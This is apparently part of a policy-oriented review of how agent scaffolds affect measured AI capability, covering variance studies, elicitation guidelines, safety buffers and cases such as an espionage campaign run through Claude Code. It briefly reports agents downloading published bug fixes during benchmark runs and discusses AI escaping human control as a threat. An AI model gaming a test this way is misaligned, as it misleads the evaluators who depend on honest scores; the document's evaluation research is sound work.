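The measure needs a clear line between a model and its enhancements, which developers have since blurred. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompt, but developers now train models to do it. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this change. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's actual compute. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

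In Anthropic's Claude models, about half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the training and half from letting the model reason for longer. Neither half adds much to the total under a rule that counts all training compute. According to a joint article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy writers, the reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and thresholds ignore compute used when the model runs.

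Developers also train models to use tools inside agent scaffolds. *WEFT* (2026), a project that trains small models for tool use, raised average scores by 9.71 points by adding two more agent frameworks to the training mixture. It is hard to choose a fair baseline for such a model. Testing it with no scaffold removes the conditions it was trained for, which lowers $p$ and makes the scaffold's gain look larger. Testing it with a basic scaffold can leave almost no gain from a more elaborate one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding search trees, separate planners or several workers to an ordinary coding agent often brought little benefit or did harm. The paper explains that training may already have fitted the model to this kind of work.

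Training can't replace every scaffold, at least for a model of fixed size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports training models to reproduce the results of a same-sized model in a scaffold. In the settings tested, the trained models still fell short after more data and longer training. On one arithmetic task, however, a model trained to write out longer reasoning matched and eventually beat a scaffold that searched for answers and checked them.

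The third step, which assumes a steady relationship between training compute and scores, has also become less reliable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A curve through those two models would be little help in estimating how more compute affects scores.

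### Estimates for current agents

None of these later studies gives a compute-equivalent gain for a current agent's scaffold. Measuring one properly would mean training a series of models that differ only in compute, then testing each with and without the scaffold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a controlled experiment of this kind for changes in training methods, using a network of about 165 million parameters. A model that small could make little use of an agent scaffold, and training a series of frontier models would be extremely expensive.

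The nearest update measures scaffold gains in running costs rather than training compute. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of the same models in more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the task cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about a hundredfold. They equate this to roughly two years of model progress, assuming that the price of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that this price falls five- to tenfold a year. At the fivefold rate, the same saving would equal nearly three years of progress.

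This saving is measured against a general-purpose scaffold that already gave models tools and let them write and run code, not against a plain model. It is also a best case, because some models became less accurate or more expensive after switching scaffolds, and the specialised scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their tests to work as well elsewhere.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared scaffolds with new generations of models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised success on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. Historically, even the strongest new models in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap had begun to close by the latest tests, perhaps because scores were nearing the top of the scale or because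 builders had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the new models. Davidson and colleagues derived lower bounds from this kind of result, in which an older model beats a newer one, but AISI compared models by date, and a newer model does not always have more training compute.

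## Whether the model or the scaffold decides performance

Running one model in several scaffolds is far cheaper than training a series of models, and many researchers have done so since late 2025. Their results seem to conflict. In some studies, changing the scaffold affects the score more than changing the model does, while in others the effect is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

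### Evidence for large effects

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, by up to 11 percentage points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the difference was up to 15 points. No other choice in setting up the test affected the scores as much.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point increase was nearly twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues take these figures from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and so benefits if people believe that scaffolds matter.

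The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports the widest gaps between scaffolds running the same model. On a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold designed for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. In a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test for general assistants, Starace found gaps of up to 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on scaffolds for small models.

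Large gaps also appear with recent models. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build whole programs from scratch, GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of 17 tasks in one scaffold and 12 in another, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 and 11. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 77 everyday computer tasks. The model passed 32% of them in Codex, 22% in Goose, 21% in Pi and 13% in Qwen Code.

### The variance thesis

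Zhang and colleagues developed results like these into a general claim, which they call the binding constraint thesis. It applies to long tasks and to frontier models of similar ability. Under those conditions, they argue, scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$, they define

$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)].$$

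$HV$ is the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, and $MV$ is the variance of different models' scores in one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept that an experiment with comparable models and long tasks would refute the thesis if the average $MV$ exceeded the average $HV$.

They tested it with the minimal, improved and full scaffolds described earlier. They chose three models that were within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, and each combination attempted the same 100 bug-fixing tasks twice. These are the average percentages solved, with the variances in squared percentage points:

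| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Variance across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 13.7 |
| Variance across models | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | |

The average variance was 18.5 across scaffolds and 2.4 across models, a ratio of 7.8. Each of the three models came first in one of the scaffolds, so any of them could have topped a leaderboard, depending on the scaffold used. The result was stable across two separate runs, with ratios of 8.7 and 6.8.

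The experiment's design favoured the thesis in two ways. The models were nearly equal in performance, so the variance across them was small from the start. The minimal scaffold was also deliberately poor. It did not even retry failed tool calls, and few builders would sell a scaffold like it. Without that scaffold, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. Three quarters of the remaining variance across scaffolds comes from GLM-5.1, which gained 9 points from the full scaffold's extra checks, while Kimi K2.6 gained 1.5. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the 7.8 ratio applies universally, and the experiment supports the thesis only under the narrow conditions they set.

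*MedicalHarness* includes a proof that clarifies what the ratio measures. The variation in a complete grid of $N$ scores has three parts. $SS_M$ comes from some models being better on average, $SS_H$ from some scaffolds being better on average, and $SS_{MH}$ from particular scaffolds suiting particular models, which statisticians call an interaction. The two averages are then

$$\overline{HV} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{N}, \qquad \overline{MV} = \frac{SS_M + SS_{MH}}{N}.$$

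The interaction counts equally in both parts of the ratio, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when $SS_H$ is larger than $SS_M$. The ratio does not measure how much of the total variation the scaffold and the model each explain. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the scaffold explains about 88% of the variation and the model about 3%, with the rest due to interaction and chance.

### Evidence for small effects

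METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Critics had objected that METR's scaffolds were too simple to show what the models could do. In February 2026, METR compared its scaffolds with the leading commercial products. One of its scaffolds, ReAct, runs a simple loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result. The other, Triframe, has some subagents propose each action and others rate the proposals.

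METR resampled its results many times to see how often each product would come out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. The products may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

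Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, which ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in Terminus-2, which works with any company's models, and in its own developer's product (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). They estimated the effect of each model and scaffold, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart and the best and worst scaffolds were 0.087 apart, so the range for models was 5.2 times as wide.

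Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point gap was borderline significant statistically. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It took only slightly more rounds, so most of the difference came from the amount of text in each round, though the scaffolds may also count tokens differently. The scaffolds also failed in different ways, with Goose tending to stop when stuck and OpenHands more often submitting plausible but wrong answers.

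None of these studies established how much of a gap is due to chance. Models sample their outputs at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and then repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

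On 445 easier tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. There were real exceptions, but they did not consistently favor one scaffold. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

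### The choice of models

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest, to Claude Opus 4.6, then among the most capable available. With such a wide range, the model is bound to explain most of the variation. They also ran each model in only two scaffolds, both competent, which limited how much the scaffold could explain. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, compared near-equal models in very unequal scaffolds.

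*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has enough data to show this effect within one experiment. Koc and colleagues ran current models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, for 53,100 attempts in all. The table shows how the sources of variation change as the comparison narrows to the best models. Koc and colleagues calculated the first two rows, and the other two apply the same method to their published scores.

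| Models compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Best five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Best three | 2% | 55% | 43% |
| Best three, without Claude Code | 37% | 36% | 27% |

The first three rows cover the same tasks and scaffolds, yet the model's share of the variation in scores falls from nearly all to nearly none. The best three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had average scores within 1.1 points of one another, so differences between them could account for little variation. Zhang and colleagues can therefore be right about comparable frontier models while Shi and colleagues are right about models in general.

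The last row shows how much the results can depend on one scaffold. The two OpenAI models scored 7 to 8 points below their own averages in Claude Code, which Anthropic develops for its own models, and excluding Claude Code removes most of the variation. Shares of variance can also make small effects look large, since 36% of a small variance is only a point or two. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds, and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, but the results barely favor it, since its average score was the highest by only a hundredth of a point.

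*MedicalHarness* falls between the extremes. Across five mid-sized models, five scaffolds and four kinds of medical task, the model explained 58% of the variation, the scaffold 12%, their interaction 12% and chance the remaining 18%. Performance varied more across models than across scaffolds for every kind of task. But with only three of the models, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance rose to 1.45 on searching long patient histories, so the choice of models could reverse the conclusion for that task.

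### Poor matches, chance and the task

A large gap between two scaffolds may mean that one is excellent or that the other is broken. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, but it scored between 58.3 and 65.1 in five of the seven scaffolds. The gap was due to the model working badly with the other two, Goose and Nanobot, partly because of trouble with their tools. This is evidence that a poorly matched scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score, but it is little evidence of how much a good scaffold can raise it.

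A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also lower scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Much of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 48-point swing probably occurred because its general-purpose scaffold was a poor fit for software work. METR, in contrast, compared good products with good simple loops, so the small gaps it found are not surprising.

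Sometimes a scaffold does well because it lets agents look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix for the bug. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. If only one scaffold had offered a web tool, it would have looked far better than the others at fixing software.

Small tests make these comparisons harder to interpret. Liu and Han calculate that a single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point gap only about half the time. *Zero2Repo* has 17 tasks and counts one run of each. Even if one scaffold solved every task the other did plus three more, the difference would not be statistically significant.

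Scaffolds matter more when the model has a smaller context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold on 169 software problems with a context window of 20,480 tokens, far below the usual size. The version that managed its context better solved 72 problems, and the other solved 43. With a large window, the two versions performed similarly on two of three benchmarks.

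Benchmark scores also depend on how the work is divided between model and scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test of extracting trade data in which the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty because it checked the records' format but not their accuracy. When the model had to make the decisions itself and the scorer compared its records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1.

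Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far the answer depends on the benchmark. They asked whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. For a benchmark with very many tasks, their measure of agreement simplifies to

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from particular scaffolds suiting particular models. A value of 1 means that the scaffold never affects the ranking. Across nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agreement ranged from 0.15 on a test of using websites to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are rough. The lowest could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

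Rankings of complete agents based on the same data were very reliable, with reliability scores of 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even testing on infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because extra tasks don't measure how the models would perform in other scaffolds.

However, a high $\rho$ shouldn't reassure a regulator too much. If a scaffold added 20 points to every model's score, the rankings would agree perfectly, but every agent built with it would be more capable than the developers' tests had suggested. Rankings are useful for choosing a model, but a rule about dangerous abilities depends on the agents' absolute capability.

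### Whether newer models absorb the scaffold

If scaffolds matter less with each generation of models, the problem with model-level reporting may shrink without any change in the rules. McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that models keep learning to do what the scaffold did for them, and engineers then delete the parts they no longer need. In 2022, the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing existed only as a prompt. In 2023, projects such as AutoGPT put models in charge of long tasks before the models were reliable enough. By early 2025, Claude Code could give a better model a few basic tools and let it run the cycle largely by itself.

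Several results fit this account. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). Epoch AI also found that scaffolds had larger effects on weaker models. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Liu and Han also tried removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line, and using a version of Claude Code that was a year older. None of these changes altered Claude Opus 5's result by more than one task.

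Zhang and colleagues reply that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, but this is weak evidence because added complexity may achieve nothing. Liu and Han cite *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which found that 35 successive releases of one scaffold nearly doubled token use without significantly improving a fixed model's score. A better argument is that deliberate work on a scaffold still improves performance. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated search that rewrote a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

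ShellBench also conflicts with the simple version of the claim. The typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 9.9 points for the five strongest models and 6.2 points for all eleven, largely because some of the strongest did badly in Claude Code. One possible reason is that training a model in a scaffold also makes it depend on that scaffold's conventions. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained further on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A model can therefore need less help from its scaffold and still vary more in performance from one scaffold to another.

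Average scores can hide some of the remaining difference between scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Yao and colleagues' tests, and its average varied little across scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full still differed by 9 points between the best scaffold and the worst. This difference matters because a nearly complete result is useless in many jobs, such as writing an exploit to break into a system.

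The evidence for absorption is strongest for general skills that every builder wants, such as planning, using a command line and recovering from errors. Developers know about these skills in advance and can train for them, and the gains show up in the developers' own tests, which helps model-level reporting. Developers can't train on the twenty-person firm's private collection of past vulnerabilities, or on a kind of scaffold that nobody has invented yet.

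### The average scaffold and the best one

For an ordinary customer, the average effect matters most. If a developer reports that its model solves 60% of a set of software tasks, the studies suggest that most competent general-purpose scaffolds would come within 5 to 10 points of that figure. Model-level reporting is therefore reasonably useful to such a customer, as long as the developer's own scaffold is competent and suits the model.

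The risk from a dangerous ability depends on the best scaffold anyone can build, because a single builder is enough to cause harm and others can copy the design. The best scaffold can be well above the average even when scaffolds usually differ little. Suppose a model's scores on a test of vulnerability-finding follow a bell curve across scaffolds, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five scaffolds would score about 53.5 on average, and the best of a thousand would score nearly 60. Real scaffolds are not independent draws from a bell curve. Builders copy one another and the model sets a ceiling, which would tend to lower the best score, but builders also try to improve their designs, which would tend to raise it.

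Deliberately improving a scaffold has produced gains larger than the differences found in most comparisons between finished products. Besides the automated search, Zhang and colleagues cite engineers at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, who raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing prompts and adding checks, without changing the model. Gains like this may be partly specific to the test. Their size also depends on how good the first version was, so they do not show how far the final version is ahead of other good scaffolds.

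Average scores can also hide abilities on individual tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on a particular task varies more with the scaffold than with the model, even when no scaffold is better overall. Liu and Han found no evidence of tasks that one scaffold reliably solved and another did not, but they had only 12 relevant cases. If Hardy and colleagues are right, two scaffolds with identical scores could find different vulnerabilities, and a developer that tested only one would miss some of what its model can do.

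Cost also affects ability, because a cheaper scaffold can make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose the firm has two scaffolds that each find a certain flaw in 2% of runs, but one uses 40 times as many tokens, as OpenCode did compared with Goose. At the same price per token, a budget that pays for 200 runs of the cheaper scaffold pays for only five of the other, so the chance of finding the flaw is 98% with one and 10% with the other. A fortyfold difference in cost is extreme, and Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost at most about four times as much as the cheapest, partly because developers charge less for text that a model has already processed. With a fourfold difference, the more expensive scaffold would get 50 runs and have a 64% chance. The two scaffolds would still score the same on a test that gives each one attempt per task.

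Epoch AI recommends comparing models on a standard scaffold, and using the leading products to find out what frontier AI can do. Even the leading products may not be enough for regulators worried about dangerous abilities. Nearly all the scaffolds in these studies are general-purpose and free for anyone to download. The studies do not include specialised products like the firm's, so the small average differences they found are weak evidence about the most capable agent someone could build on a given model.

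## How developers test for scaffolds they have not seen

The twenty-person firm builds its product after the developer has released the model, so the developer can't include that product in its tests. The developer has to rely on elicitation instead, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires.

### Elicitation step by step

Testers begin with a threat, such as a criminal gang that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software, and decide how much skill, money and time the gang has. They build or borrow scaffolds that the gang could obtain. They run the model in these scaffolds with increasing amounts of inference compute until its scores level off, then read the logs of failed runs to see what went wrong. Finally, they add a margin for anything they missed.

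METR (2024) published detailed guidelines for the middle steps. The aim is to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work by someone else. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason step by step, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context window. Testers who have several scaffolds should use the one that scores highest. The choice of scaffold can affect how well a model performs dangerous tasks. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), agents running the same model solved 31 of 70 tasks in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode.

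Testers improve the scaffold on a development set of tasks and take the final score from a separate test set, so that the scaffold doesn't merely fit the test. METR asks them to sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. A bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds when a little further training would stop the refusals. Testers should fix these failures or count the runs as successes.
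- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical point. Testers should try to reduce these on the development set but accept any that remain in the final test.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step with great care makes fewer mistakes, for example, but may run out of tokens.

Elicitation failure can still occur with this sorting. METR acknowledges that a "real" failure can come from a crude scaffold when a better one would take a lot of work to build, and a specialist builder may do that work. Builders can also use fixes that a general tester would avoid. The firm's agent only has to find vulnerabilities, so the firm can accept a change that ruins the agent's performance at everything else. METR allows testers to treat such tradeoffs as easily fixable, and they probably should when the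 threat is specialised. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* also warns that testers may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

When they finish, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

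METR applied many of these checks in November 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold but under an hour in OpenAI's Codex, although the two tests did not use identical tasks. METR's staff read the failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, and removing them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but did not verify this. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report.

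An evaluation like this usually takes at least one to two weeks and about a thousand runs, six per task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. More runs would help on only some tasks. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. But six failures don't prove that a task is beyond the agent's ability, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per run would fail all six runs more than half the time.

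### The budgets that developers disclose

Developers describe some of their test settings in system cards and research posts. The table shows settings for hacking tests that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

| Tester | Test | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Professional-level hacking puzzles | Solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds |
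| OpenAI | 15 simulated computer networks | Solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds |
| OpenAI | CVE-Bench: 34 web applications with known flaws | Average of single attempts |
| Anthropic | SCONE-Bench: 405 blockchain contracts that attackers had exploited | Solved if any of 8 attempts succeeds |
| AISI | Two simulated computer networks | 100 million tokens per attempt |

These budgets are far below the firm's two hundred runs. At the firm's 2% chance per run, a model would find a given flaw 15% of the time in eight attempts, 28% in sixteen and 98% in two hundred. A reader also needs to know which tools and information the model had. In OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, the model gets neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. This imitates an outside attacker fairly well, but not the firm, whose customers hand over their code.

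A token budget that is large enough for one model may be too small for the next. GPT-4o's performance on AISI's simulated networks levelled off well before 10 million tokens, but AISI gave later models ten times as many. Testers who keep last year's limit could underestimate a newer model because it ran out of tokens.

Several developers also report results on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks built by the security company Irregular. Irregular told Epoch AI that the developers' figures are comparable. In single attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of the scenarios, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Mythos 5 36.7%. Google reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro. A shared test makes models easier to compare, but it can't measure how much a better scaffold would help any of them.

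### A margin for scaffolds nobody has built

Davidson and colleagues argue that developers should treat every measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound, because later enhancements may increase that ability. They suggest a safety buffer, so that protections such as restricted access take effect below the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. They cite a rule Anthropic adopted in 2023. Under this rule, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold for further protections if it passed at least half the tasks.

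Suppose a developer has ten vulnerability-finding tasks and would consider an agent dangerous if it succeeded at least half the time on five of them. In testing, the model succeeds 12% of the time on six tasks and 1% of the time on the other four. If the pass mark for each task is 50%, the model passes none and the developer releases it without restrictions. Lowering the pass mark to 10% means the model passes six tasks, so the developer applies protections.

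With a 10% pass mark, the buffer covers an attacker who makes about seven attempts, since seven attempts turn a 10% chance of success into 52% if runs are independent and the attacker can recognise a success. To cover an attacker who makes two hundred, the mark would have to be about 0.35%, and the developer would need nearly 300 runs of each task to expect a single success at that rate. If the attacker's scaffold also makes each run twenty times as likely to succeed, as the firm's tools and private data did in the earlier example, the mark falls to about 0.017%, or one success in nearly 6,000 runs. Few developers would pay for that many runs of every task, and a mark that low would probably restrict many harmless models too.

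The right buffer size also depends on how much enhancements will add in total, and Davidson and colleagues don't know whether that total has a ceiling. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a year of enhancements would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by anywhere from 4 to 40. On a test where tenfold compute adds 10 points, a one-year buffer would therefore need to be between 6 and 16 points. People are left exposed if the buffer is too small, but an overly large one keeps useful models from customers such as the firm.

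A developer can use a smaller buffer if it watches how customers use the model and can respond. Davidson and colleagues suggest analysing the text that customers send and receive, limiting how often they can call the model, and withdrawing features that turn out to be risky. These measures require the model to stay on servers the developer controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy elsewhere, so the buffer has to cover every future enhancement.

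### From a ceiling to an attacker's budget

Goemans and colleagues consider a model's absolute ceiling increasingly hard to measure, because nobody can try every scaffold or pay for unlimited runs. They describe developers moving to the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A developer might give three security engineers $50,000 of inference compute and six weeks, and report how many flaws they found in a set of test programs. It could run the same test with an amateur who has a free scaffold, $200 and a weekend. A regulator could use these two results more easily than a claim about the most the model could ever do.

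The results would go out of date quickly. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate, the work that cost $50,000 would cost between $5,000 and $10,000 a year later, within reach of many more people. The method also depends on imagining the right attackers. A spy agency may have undisclosed vulnerabilities that the testers lack, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on tests that include such assets. They accept that even under a flexible standard, a developer may not be able to anticipate everything outsiders will do.

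They therefore want testing to continue after release. Developers would watch benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites, research papers and social media for new ways to get more out of a model, then retest their released models with those methods. They would also exchange information about attackers with other organisations. This should work well for public scaffolds, although developers can't repeat a one- or two-week test for every new release. Watching these sources won't reveal a scaffold like the firm's, which never appears on a leaderboard.

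Forecasting could cover some of what testing misses. Goemans and colleagues consider it most promising for gains from inference computation, where researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and even the present gain from restricted assets is difficult to estimate. They concede that safety decisions can't yet rely heavily on forecasts.

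In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast how much time horizons could grow in six months. It resampled its past measurements to get a range of plausible growth rates, projected them forward and took a figure near the top of the range. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured time horizon. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for AI to greatly accelerate AI research or survive on its own outside human control, the two dangers it was studying. The forecast was mainly about future OpenAI models and assumed that no breakthrough would interrupt the trend, but an outsider's new scaffold could be one.

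### Poetiq and other companies' models

For example, a small outside company called Poetiq got more from a model than the model's developer did. Its scaffold solves the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this type of scaffold a refinement loop because it repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate program for each puzzle.

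According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, and the organisers, ARC Prize, later verified a score of 54% at $30.57 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's high-computation version of Gemini 3, had scored 45% at $77.16. Poetiq built its system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so an outside company beat the model's developer by 9 points at about 40% of the cost. Poetiq's system was still expensive compared with Claude Opus 4.5, which ARC Prize lists at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle.

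The scaffold also worked with a rival's model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 75% with the scaffold, above the human average of 60%, without special training. This result did not come from the official private test, and one observer questioned whether the method would work on anything except these puzzles.

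Google had expected extra computation to raise Gemini 3's score, since Deep Think works that way, but Google had not reached the score that Poetiq did. No dangerous ability was at stake, so this was not a failure of safety testing, but it makes such a failure easier to imagine. In finding vulnerabilities, as in ARC-AGI-2, a scaffold can check a candidate answer automatically and send the model back to try again. The GPT-5.2 result also suggests that developers can take a precaution with little extra effort, by running each new model in the best scaffolds that outsiders built for earlier ones.

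### Big Sleep and the espionage campaign

Google DeepMind built Big Sleep, an agent that finds vulnerabilities, and so was the first to find out what its models could do in a specialised scaffold. This took a dedicated project, and a routine release test with a general-purpose agent might have missed the models' ability to find vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues note that many third parties have since built their own vulnerability-finding systems, so a developer without a project like Big Sleep could easily learn about the ability from someone else.

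In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign. The group had built a complex scaffold around the product, and Goemans and colleagues cite the case as evidence of what skilled attackers can do with someone else's model. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's tests had missed something, because the campaign alone doesn't show whether the group used abilities that Anthropic hadn't measured before release. Anthropic already knew that its models could carry out long sequences of commands, since it had built Claude Code for that purpose.

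The campaign is better evidence of a mitigation failure, because the safeguards did not stop the group from using the model. A buffer might have led to tighter restrictions on the model from the start, but Anthropic was able to disrupt the operation while it was under way because it monitored how customers used the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and cheaper models

Testing found Claude Mythos Preview's dangerous hacking ability in time to restrict access. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, after internal assessments had pointed to significant advances in hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

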